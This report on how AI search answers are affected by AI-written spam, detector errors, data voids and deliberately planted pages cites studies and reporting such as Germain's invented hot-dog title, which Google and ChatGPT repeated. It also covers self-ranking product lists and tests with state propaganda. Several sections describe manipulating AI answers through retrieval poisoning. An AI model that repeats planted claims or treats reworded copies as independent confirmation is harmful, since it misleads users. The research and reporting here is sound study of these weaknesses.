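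The rest of the conversation can matter as much as the instruction. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Gemma was 32 percentage points less likely to decline to answer when the evidence did not settle the question if the assistant had already given a confident reply. A user insisting on a claim made gpt-oss 41 points more likely to decline. However, the user had asked for confirmation, and the researchers counted "I can't confirm that" as declining.

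Even if a model always recognised missing evidence, declining to answer in those cases would lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models are often right without sufficient evidence because they remember the answer. People who need a source they can check may accept that loss more readily than people who want a quick answer to an easy question.

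## How much AI-written spam reaches search results and AI answers?

An accurate citation can still lead to a worthless page. Much of the worry about AI search answers concerns search spam, meaning pages made mainly to rank in search or be cited by AI, with little regard for whether they help readers. Language models have made such pages very cheap to produce. By recent estimates, AI writes about half of new English-language articles, but a much smaller share of the articles that Google ranks or AI answers cite. These estimates don't measure spam, because they include many useful AI-written articles and leave out the large amount of spam that people write.

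### Why search spam pays

Advertisements pay a site for visits or clicks, and affiliate links pay it a commission when a visitor follows one and buys something. Fortune (2024) explains that a site full of affiliate links can be lucrative if it reaches the top of Google's results. Neither kind of income depends on whether the page answered the visitor's question. For example, MediaPost describes sites that publish low-effort obituaries soon after somebody dies, fill them with advertisements and earn money from people searching for the name.

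Before language models, the cost of writing limited this business. A human-written article costs hundreds of dollars, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search.

Suppose a page about the fictional Tarnby P40 pump gets 40 visits a year and earns an average of 3 cents per visit, or $1.20 a year. The costs and earnings below are also invented.

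| Type of page | Cost | Visits needed to recover it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a paid writer | $200 | 6,667 | 167 years |
| Generated, then checked by a technician for ten minutes | $5.05 | 169 | 4 years |
| Generated and never checked | $0.05 | 2 | Under 3 weeks |

The owner doesn't need to know in advance which pages will find readers. If 10,000 unchecked pages cost $500 and only 500 of them get their 40 visits a year, the site still earns $600 in the first year. Having the technician check all of them would have added $50,000. A page on a popular subject with 100,000 visits could easily earn enough to cover a writer and a check. On a rare subject, only the unchecked page makes money, and few people who know enough to notice a mistake will read it.

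*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 18 sites, mostly about recipes, homes and lifestyle, that share one Google advertising account. Each covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts under the name of one fictitious author. Another group of 32 sites has no advertisements or affiliate links. Its pages link to sites that pay for those links to raise their own search rankings, so the owner can earn money without any readers.

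### A year of product searches

Search spam is much older than ChatGPT. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 searches for "best" followed by a type of product, from headphones to anvils. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results) in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

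Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% from Bing, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 18% from a simple research search engine, but only 2.35% of a large sample of the web. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording. Respected product testers use affiliate links too, so a link alone doesn't make a page spam. The researchers therefore also sorted the most common sites by hand, and classed 9% of them as spam for Startpage, 23% for Bing and 31% for DuckDuckGo.

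Google changed its ranking software several times during the year. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, but pages with many affiliate links then regained ground until the next one. Even so, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start. Bing's results also improved, though they had started out worse. The pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all three search engines, so the answer to the paper's title question is mixed.

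The study did not measure AI-written text. Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that some pages were AI-generated, but they counted links and repeated words and did not run an AI detector. They chose product reviews because these are especially vulnerable to affiliate marketing, so the results may not apply to a search for a torque setting. However, the researchers mention spam that targets rare searches to dominate them.

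### The AI-written share of web pages

Graphite ran three commercial AI-text detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-written if a detector judged most of the text to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share of AI-written articles rose from almost nothing to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was 49.9% in early 2026.

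Graphite has a commercial interest here, because it sells advice on ranking in search and being cited by AI. The companies that let it use their AI detectors for the study also benefit from concern about AI text. But academic researchers have found similar growth. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new English-language pages from the Internet Archive and estimated that about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The sample was not limited to articles, which may explain why this figure is lower than Graphite's.

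The share of AI-written pages is lower across the whole web, because many pages date from before ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of pages across all languages, and 33% of English pages, had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

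The last two studies used the same archive and the same main detector, so their estimates of 10% and 33% are surprisingly far apart. The difference probably comes from how they counted pages. The Pew researchers counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited, while Visokay and colleagues counted any AI-edited page, left out very short ones and corrected for AI text that the detector had missed.

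Visokay and colleagues also found that the AI-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off at half, the share of all pages will keep rising as new articles accumulate, but that alone would not make it rise faster. The faster growth may have come from other kinds of page catching up with articles, or from people using AI to rewrite older pages.

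AI text has grown fastest on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites had AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected sites and 5.8% on US government sites. A reader looking for a specialist's notes on an old pump might expect to find them on a little-connected site.

### The share that ranks in search

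Graphite's study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, covers 31,493 search terms in ten categories. In June 2025 the firm collected the first two pages of Google results for each term and kept the articles written in English. A detector classed 14% of these articles as AI-written, but only 7% of those ranked first. It classed 10.8% of technology articles as AI-written with high confidence, compared with 4.5% of food articles.

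In an academic check, He and Govindan searched Bing, not Google, for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results. They judged whole websites instead of single pages, using 15 pages from each. A detector that is wrong about some pages will usually be right about most of them, so in testing this method mislabelled only about one in 800 human-written sites as AI-written.

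For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-written site. This is a share of searches, each with ten chances to include such a site, so it isn't directly comparable with Graphite's 14%. The 2,470 mostly AI-written sites that He and Govindan found appeared about six times each, making up roughly 15,000 of some 200,000 results, or 7.5%. The true share is probably higher, because nearly half of the results led to sites with too little suitable text to classify. Of the sites that could be classified, 13.6% were mostly AI-written.

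The two studies had different results on ranking. Graphite found that AI-written articles tended to rank lower on Google than human-written ones for the same search term. On Bing, the other study found almost no difference, with a typical rank of 12th for mostly AI-written sites and 11th for the others. Google and Bing may treat such pages differently, but the studies also used different questions, detectors and units, so they are not a fair comparison of the two search engines.

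Some of the sites on Bing had changed hands or purpose. HackySackGame.com, once an unused address, now offered advice on injuries. On another site, every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with formatting code that almost certainly came from a language model, so the publisher had apparently not read even the first line.

### The share that AI answers cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. Most of the questions came from people who had used AI search tools or a climate chatbot. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. The Pangram detector classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI-written.

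The researchers had first tested Pangram on 200 texts from before ChatGPT and 200 they had generated with recent models, and it made no mistakes. It then did not flag 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Nobody confirmed that AI had written all of those articles, so people may have written some of the ones Pangram did not flag. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat their 16% as a lower bound.

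| Tool | AI-written share of cited sources | AI-written sources per question |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 1.1 |

ChatGPT had the lowest share, but it cited about twice as many sources as Gemini, so users of the two would have seen about the same number of AI-written sources. AI-written sources made up 16.3% of the sources cited for health questions, 13.3% for the environment and 11% for politics. These three figures are shares of all cited sources, including those whose text the researchers could not extract, so they would be somewhat higher if calculated the same way as the overall 16%.

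Nearly all of the AI-written sources came from outside the 25 most cited websites, and two-thirds of the websites with any such source had just one. Not all of the sources look like spam, as they include pages on Reddit, a United Nations site and a US government archive of medical papers. Readers would have had little chance of recognising them as AI-written, since the researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none.

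Graphite's 2025 study found a similar overall figure. It turned 1,000 search terms into questions and found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT were AI-written, as were 18% of those cited by Perplexity. Graphite's figures for these two tools may be higher than Allaham and Diakopoulos's because it counted only articles, while they included other kinds of page.

### What detector errors do to these figures

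AI-text detectors look for wording patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly classes as AI-written. With a rate of 4%, a detector would class about 4% of pages as AI-written even if none were. Researchers can estimate the rate by testing the detector on text published before ChatGPT. Graphite did this in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* for the detector it used in its search study, and got 4.2%. Its later study tested Pangram on 15,700 older articles and got 1.8%. Pangram made no mistakes in another test, but that test covered only 200 texts.

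The table gives figures corrected for false positives and missed AI texts, using Agnoli and colleagues' method of correcting for their model judge's mistakes. For Pangram's miss rate, it uses both Graphite's estimate of 1.4% and the 31% from the seven suspect sites.

| Estimate | Classed as AI-written | False-positive rate | Missed | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | 49.9% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 49.6% |
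| Articles in Google results, June 2025 (Graphite) | 14% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Articles in first place on Google (Graphite) | 7% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Sources cited by AI tools (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | 16% | 1.8% | 1.4% to 31% | 15% to 21% |

The correction barely changes the estimated share of new articles that are AI-written, but it cuts the estimate for articles ranked first on Google by more than half. False positives matter most when AI-written pages are rare, because the detector then has many more human-written pages to misclassify. The corrected figures are still approximate, since error rates on ranked or cited pages may differ from those in the tests.

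Detectors often make mistakes on familiar or formulaic text. Software by He and Govindan flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because language models see so much of that text in training. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 39 older articles and another wrongly flagged 31, with none in common. Both detectors flagged 45 of the newer articles, so a page flagged independently by two detectors is much more likely to be AI-written than a page flagged by only one.

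Free detectors increasingly miss AI-written text. The software in He and Govindan's study recognised nearly all the test sites they built in 2025 with the website builder Wix. In September 2026, after Wix had changed its system, they built 67 more, and the software recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. With Pangram, the software recognised all 67 Wix sites, but using Pangram for the whole study would have cost over 300 times as much. Because the software misses such sites, their figures for Bing are likely to be too low.

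Some pages can't be labelled simply as human-written or AI-written. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that a writer may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article that is otherwise their own.

### AI-written does not mean false

Detectors assess a text's wording, not its accuracy. A plumber might use a language model to turn accurate notes into a readable page, and a careless person can write nonsense without one.

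To look for a link between AI text and errors on the web, Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from pages published in different months. They found no significant rise in false claims in months with more AI text. But each person checked claims from only five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over nearly three years, or about eight a month, and could easily have missed a real difference. It also compared months rather than directly comparing AI-written pages with human-written ones.

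The Wikipedia study found that articles flagged as AI-written had fewer references and fewer links to other articles than new articles in general, so their claims are harder to check, even if correct. Whether such pages make AI answers less accurate depends on how search tools use them.

### What Google forbids

Google does not ban AI-written pages. In March 2024 it introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether software, people or both produce the pages. An earlier rule covered automatically generated text, but it had become hard to tell how a page was made, according to Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*. In its guidance for website owners, Google accepts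 AI as a tool for research and for organising original material, but warns that using it to make many pages that add no value may break the rule.

Google's most recent change to its spam policies came on 15 May 2026, when it clarified that they also cover AI-generated responses in its search, PPC Land reported. The current policy counts attempts to manipulate those responses as spam. Google extended its existing rules and did not add new ones.

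There is little evidence on how well the 2024 rule has worked. Graphite found that AI-written articles made up 12% of Google's results in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025. Both figures come from after the rule took effect, and Graphite used a different detector each time, so they can't show whether the rule reduced spam. The study by Bevendorff and colleagues ended before the rule existed, but much of the improvement they saw after earlier updates was temporary, so a single check soon after an update can mislead.

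### Is ranking keeping spam out?

Graphite reports that half of new articles are AI-written, but only 14% of the articles in Google's results are, and the share is even lower among those ranked first. The firm suspects that the AI-written share of new articles stopped growing because publishers found that such articles didn't rank.

Comparing those two figures exaggerates the effect of ranking, because Google can also show articles from before ChatGPT. A fairer comparison is with everything online at the time. Working back from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report puts the share of English-language pages with AI text at about 20% in June 2025, while the corrected share in Google's results was 10%. This suggests that ranking halved the share of AI text, rather than cutting it by nearly three-quarters, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

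None of these studies measured how much AI text is spam, so they give only indirect support to the view that spam is winning. That support comes from the faster growth since 2025, the results from Bing, the high share of AI-written sources in Copilot's answers and the recovery of affiliate pages after each of Google's updates. Most of this evidence concerns AI text in general, so the totals include local businesses that use AI to describe their services as well as a site with 20,000 posts about eggs.

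Both views may be right, but about different searches. A search engine can push a poor page down only if it has better pages to put above it. Popular subjects usually have plenty of these, but there may be only one manual, or none, that gives the torque setting of an uncommon pump. The studies report averages over thousands of searches without separating common searches from rare ones, so the share of AI-written pages in results for niche technical questions could be well above any of these figures.

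## What happens when AI search relies on AI-written or planted pages?

An AI search tool may retrieve a false page and repeat it as fact. It may also find many pages that repeat one another, and their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose a parts shop's blog wrongly gives 9 Nm for revision B of the fictional Tarnby P40. If the tool finds only the blog, the engineer gets the wrong figure with one link. If ten other sites have used a language model to reword the blog, the engineer may get the same wrong figure with eleven links and trust it more.

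Researchers have produced both problems in lab experiments. On the live web, planted pages have influenced chatbots' answers on subjects that almost nobody else had written about, but chatbots have mostly not repeated false stories about major news events.

### When copies look like confirmation

News outlets copied one another long before AI. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the checked matches were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The study's software, which compares wording, detected 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the rewrites when three language models each rewrote 200 articles.

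The researchers then showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior information about them. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
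| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies of a claim as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. It still accepted 36% when given a note that these were rewrites of one story.

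These figures partly reflect the answer options, which were limited to "true" and "false". When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims with a single report, but it still accepted all the claims with three differently worded reports. The models didn't do any searching, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in AI search. But language models can easily reword a page, and rewording makes copies harder for both software and models to recognise.

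### When AI-written pages crowd the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the search company Naver, simulated a web that gradually fills with AI text. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages for each from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question and added these one at a time until two-thirds of the pages were AI-written. At each stage, a ranker picked ten pages, and GPT-5-nano used them to write an answer with citations.

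They compared two rankers. BM25, a long-established keyword method, scores a page by how often it contains the search words, giving more weight to rare words. The other, GPT-5-nano itself, judged the pages by their meaning.

They also ran the whole test with two kinds of AI-written page. Some were search-optimised articles that combined several of the original pages. Others were misleading pages in which the model had replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The next table shows the results when AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool.

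| Pages added | Ranker | AI share of the top ten | AI share of citations | Answer accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | Keyword | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Search-optimised | Model | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Misleading | Keyword | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Misleading | Model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

If pages had been picked at random, 67% of the top ten would have been AI-written, so both rankers favoured the search-optimised articles. Accuracy hardly changed, and a model judge found the right answer in 67% of the articles, compared with 52% of the pages from Google. Yu and colleagues see a hidden weakness because the answers look as good as before but rest on a narrower range of evidence. All the new articles came from the same ten pages, so they added links but no new evidence. However, the researchers inferred the loss of diversity from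 the AI share of the results and did not count how many different facts or viewpoints remained.

The misleading pages did much less well. With the keyword ranker, they made up 24% of the top ten when they were half the pool and 19% when they were two-thirds, far below their share. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, since the judge found the right answer in 38% of the misleading pages. The model ranker excluded nearly all the misleading pages, but running a model on every search costs much more.

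The fall in accuracy from 68.2% to 65.6% may be mostly noise. With the model ranker, accuracy varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost no misleading pages got through.

Two features of the test made it easier to keep the misleading pages out. The misleading pages did not borrow keywords from the original pages, as the search-optimised articles did, so a determined spammer's pages might rank higher. Every question also kept its ten original pages, while an engineer asking about an uncommon pump may not have a similar set of pages to fall back on.

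### When a model reads its own answers

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested a tighter loop, in which a model's own answers become its sources. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, the marketing agency whose estimates of AI-written articles appeared earlier, and some of their 1,019 questions came from the agency's tool for tracking AI answers. Most of the 1,019 asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest were open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand.

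Druck and Smith started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. A model wrote ten answers from these pages and then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. They ran three versions of this process.

| Simulation | What changed in each round | Rounds | Runs that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replaced every source | 10 | 88% to 91% |
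| Replace One | One of the model's articles replaced one original source | 20 | 69% to 98% |
| Search | One article joined a pool, from which a search picked ten extracts | up to 30 | 74% to 83% |

"Collapse" means that the ten answers became essentially the same. For comparisons, all ten had to name exactly the same items. For open questions, GPT-5.2 had to judge every sampled pair to be paraphrases. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.2 this way, and used Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Replace One only. Of 1,528 runs, 79.6% ended in collapse. Depending on the experiment, 2% to 32% of the questions already met this definition before the model saw any of its own articles.

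In Replace One, replacing one source with an article written by GPT-5.2 Chat raised the share of the model's comparison questions that met the definition from 3% to 23%. The model cited its own articles 39% of the time, other AI-written pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Its own articles tended to answer the question more directly, but among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the others. The experiment can't show whether the model cited its own articles more often because of their content or their style.

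A collapsed answer can still be correct. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because they should get the same answer every time. A model that gave the engineer 6 Nm in ten answers out of ten would count as collapsed, even though it was right. The simulations do show that chance can decide which answer survives. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first lists of the best video games but had vanished by the end. In nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, different names survived each time.

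*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that complete false claims appeared more often when AI-generated text went back into circulation, although the new text endorsed them less openly. Cautious wording may therefore mean that a claim has passed through several models, not that anyone has checked it.

### What these simulations can't show

In their simulation, Druck and Smith could vary whether the model's own articles were added while keeping everything else fixed. The collapse did not happen when they added none, which showed that the articles caused it. A study of live search results could not isolate the cause as clearly.

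A drawback of this method is that the researchers also decide what the web contains. In both studies, AI-written pages were continually added while nobody published anything else, corrected a mistake or took a page down. Commercial search engines also weigh a site's reputation and the links to it, and may filter out near-duplicates. An AI share of 67% is well above the estimates for today's search results. Nobody knows how many of the pages that ChatGPT cites began as ChatGPT's own answers. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that collapse is already happening, and Yu and colleagues call for tests on the live web.

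### Data voids

A data void is a search for which few or no reliable pages exist, so whatever anyone has published fills the results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both claimed to have tens of thousands of results for the name, but most on the first page came from services that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. So few people searched for the name that anyone with a new website and a little effort could have reached the first page.

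Some people exploit data voids. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in the small town of Sutherland Springs, Texas. Before reliable reports appeared, people posted false claims linking him to the left-wing Antifa movement, and these soon influenced the first page of search results. Even headlines denying the rumour helped to spread it.

If a poor page ranks first because few others cover the subject, the language model that reads it may also have little knowledge to check it against, because models learn less about subjects that few people have written about. In a study by Metales and colleagues, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted 16% to 31% of the false claims when three identical reports contradicted a fact the models should have known, and 76% to 100% when the reports were about invented people.

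Once one misleading page has been planted, adding more may have little further effect. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that research agents never reached a particular false conclusion on their own. They did so in 54.7% of cases on average after the researchers injected one misleading document, and in 58.3% with five.

Golebiewski and boyd say that removing bad pages doesn't fix a data void, because new bad pages can replace them. Somebody has to publish good pages, which for the Tarnby P40 might mean the manufacturer putting the revision B manual online.

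### Planted pages on the live web

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own little-visited website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The page cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also invented traffic police who were skilled with hula hoops, and when his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described them as real.

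A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title with a page of her own but failed. Germain thinks this was because his claim had by then gained support from other blogs and from his own BBC article, even though the article explained that the claim was false.

This was a single reporter's stunt, but a larger test had similar results. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues published articles on public websites in April 2026 and questioned ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's. Within a week, eight of the ten cited the articles about an invented concept. Only three cited the articles on a matter of opinion that many pages already discussed.

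That difference fits the idea of a data void, but competition from other pages can't be the whole explanation, because only three tools cited the articles about an invented product. Tools also sometimes cited the articles without adopting their claims. After a tool first cited the articles, 32% of its answers on the invented concept repeated their made-up details, compared with about 5% for the product and 4% for the matter of opinion.

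Where a page appears also matters. When the researchers put 40 posts about one little-covered place on their own website, no tool cited any of them within a week. Germain's site may have had some standing that theirs lacked. Some tools kept citing articles for several days after the researchers deleted them.

Scientists can also end up citing planted claims. In 2024 a researcher named Thunström posted two papers about an invented disease, one of which stated that it was entirely made up. Within weeks, major chatbots were describing the disease as real, ThePrint reports. Some scientists also cited the papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so a reader looking for a second source for the chatbots' claim could have found one.

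### Companies that rank themselves first

Some companies plant pages for commercial gain by publishing lists of the best products in a category and ranking themselves first. In Search Engine Land's *There is a growing spam problem in Google AI Overviews*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes AI Overviews repeating such rankings as fact. Germain also found companies influencing answers about health products and personal finance.

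These lists are common among the sources for software recommendations. *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, covers 18,084 questions about software on Google Search and five AI products. Between 34% and 47% of the lists these services cited promoted the publisher's own product. Of those, 87% ranked the publisher first and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection.

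Getting a self-promotional list cited does not guarantee that AI search will recommend the company that published it. Ray (2026) argues in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google now appears to cite such lists but may recommend the rivals they name. Makosiewicz (2026) describes the same pattern for the marketing-software company Ahrefs in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*.

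Figures from Scrunch, which sells tools for appearing in AI answers, suggest the opposite. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited the brand's own list and 19% otherwise. But AI search tools are more likely to cite a company's list when the company is already relevant to the question, so the list may not have caused the whole difference.

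Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. Under Google's spam policy, which it clarified in May 2026, sites that try to manipulate AI answers may rank lower or disappear from its results, but the policy doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Germain's test since the clarification. Studies published between June and September 2026 still describe AI tools citing self-promotional lists, although some of their data may predate it.

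### Chatbots and state propaganda

The best evidence that AI search can resist planted falsehoods comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

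In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the story roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery.

The chatbots also did better than ordinary search results, even though NPR graded the search engines generously. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so it could pass because of one link that a reader might not have chosen. A chatbot failed in this comparison if its answer did not challenge the story at all. Chatbots can also find corrections that a reader would miss. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online literacy, told NPR that an AI tool had found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

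The AI summaries on search pages did worse than the chatbots and left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions it had failed after NPR shared them with Microsoft.

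Some answers repeated a false claim but added a caveat. Meta AI said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, so bad sources may have contributed to some of its errors.

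The chatbots had more coverage from other sources to draw on in this test than in Germain's. Many journalists cover the wars and governments that the propaganda concerned, but nobody else had reason to write about hot-dog contests between technology reporters. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, compared false claims that had received different amounts of coverage and found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

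## Why are niche technical questions harder to answer reliably?

A niche technical question is a practical question that few people have written about and whose answer depends on details such as a version or part number. Four separate causes make AI search answers to such questions less reliable. The table shows how each one applies to a fictional pump, the Tarnby P40, whose cover screws must be tightened to 9 Nm on revision A and 6 Nm on revision B.

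| Cause | With the pump | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Little text in training | The model met the P40 on only a few pages and can't recall a torque figure | A search |
| Few good pages to retrieve | The revision B manual isn't online, so the search returns a parts shop's blog | Somebody publishing the manual |
| An answer that holds for one version only | The search returns the revision A manual, which is genuine and correct | A page that names the revision, and a user who mentions it |
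| Errors that appear only in use | The answer reads just as well with 9 Nm as with 6 Nm | A test, or advice from someone who has done the job |

The causes don't always occur together. For example, a popular programming library may have thousands of good pages, but a user can still get a command that the latest version no longer accepts.

### How advice for a neighbouring version fails

Suppose revision A of the pump has a bronze cover and revision B has a plastic one, so the screws need a different torque. An engineer with a revision B asks for the setting and gets 9 Nm, with a link to the manufacturer's revision A manual. A careful reader would find almost nothing wrong, because the manual comes from the manufacturer, gives 9 Nm, and shows a cover with eight screws like the one on the bench. The screws also tighten normally. Three weeks later the plastic cracks around one of the holes and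 the pump leaks, and by then the engineer is more likely to suspect the new seal than the torque.

A manual for a completely different pump would have done less harm, because the reader could have seen that the drawing didn't match. The more alike two versions are, the harder it is for a reader to tell that the advice is for the other one.

A citation test could also miss this mistake. If the software splits the answer into atomic claims and one reads "the cover screws need 9 Nm", the manual supports it. The claim fails the test only if it still includes the words "revision B".

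A language model can make an error by using a real name in the wrong place, as happens with Ember, a JavaScript framework for building websites. Programmers can load a module called @ember/service in their code, so the name appears in many working programs. But Ember supplies that module only as part of its main package, so it cannot be installed separately. Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that language models extend the naming pattern to installation commands. Someone who knows Ember moderately well would recognise the name and might see nothing wrong with the command.

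### How much models learn about rare subjects

The classic evidence on rare knowledge comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which studied models without web search. The researchers used software that recognises names to search 2.1 terabytes of text and count the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

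The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. These document counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 documents checked contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful.

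To check whether questions about rare subjects are harder for everyone, the researchers also measured people's accuracy. People who could see the necessary background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that the number of documents affects accuracy and doesn't just reflect how easy a question is.

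Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested whether retrieval makes up for weak memory. Their test set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about facts such as who directed a film or where somebody was born. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A far smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, did nearly as well on those, at about 15%, so greater size had mostly helped with popular subjects.

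The researchers then gave GPT-3 the Wikipedia paragraph that best matched each question.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of seven percentage points. It helped most with obscure subjects and sometimes reduced accuracy on popular ones, where the model's memory was already good. Much of the difference is explained by whether the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer. It did for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong and 11% of those that GPT-3 got wrong both with and without retrieval.

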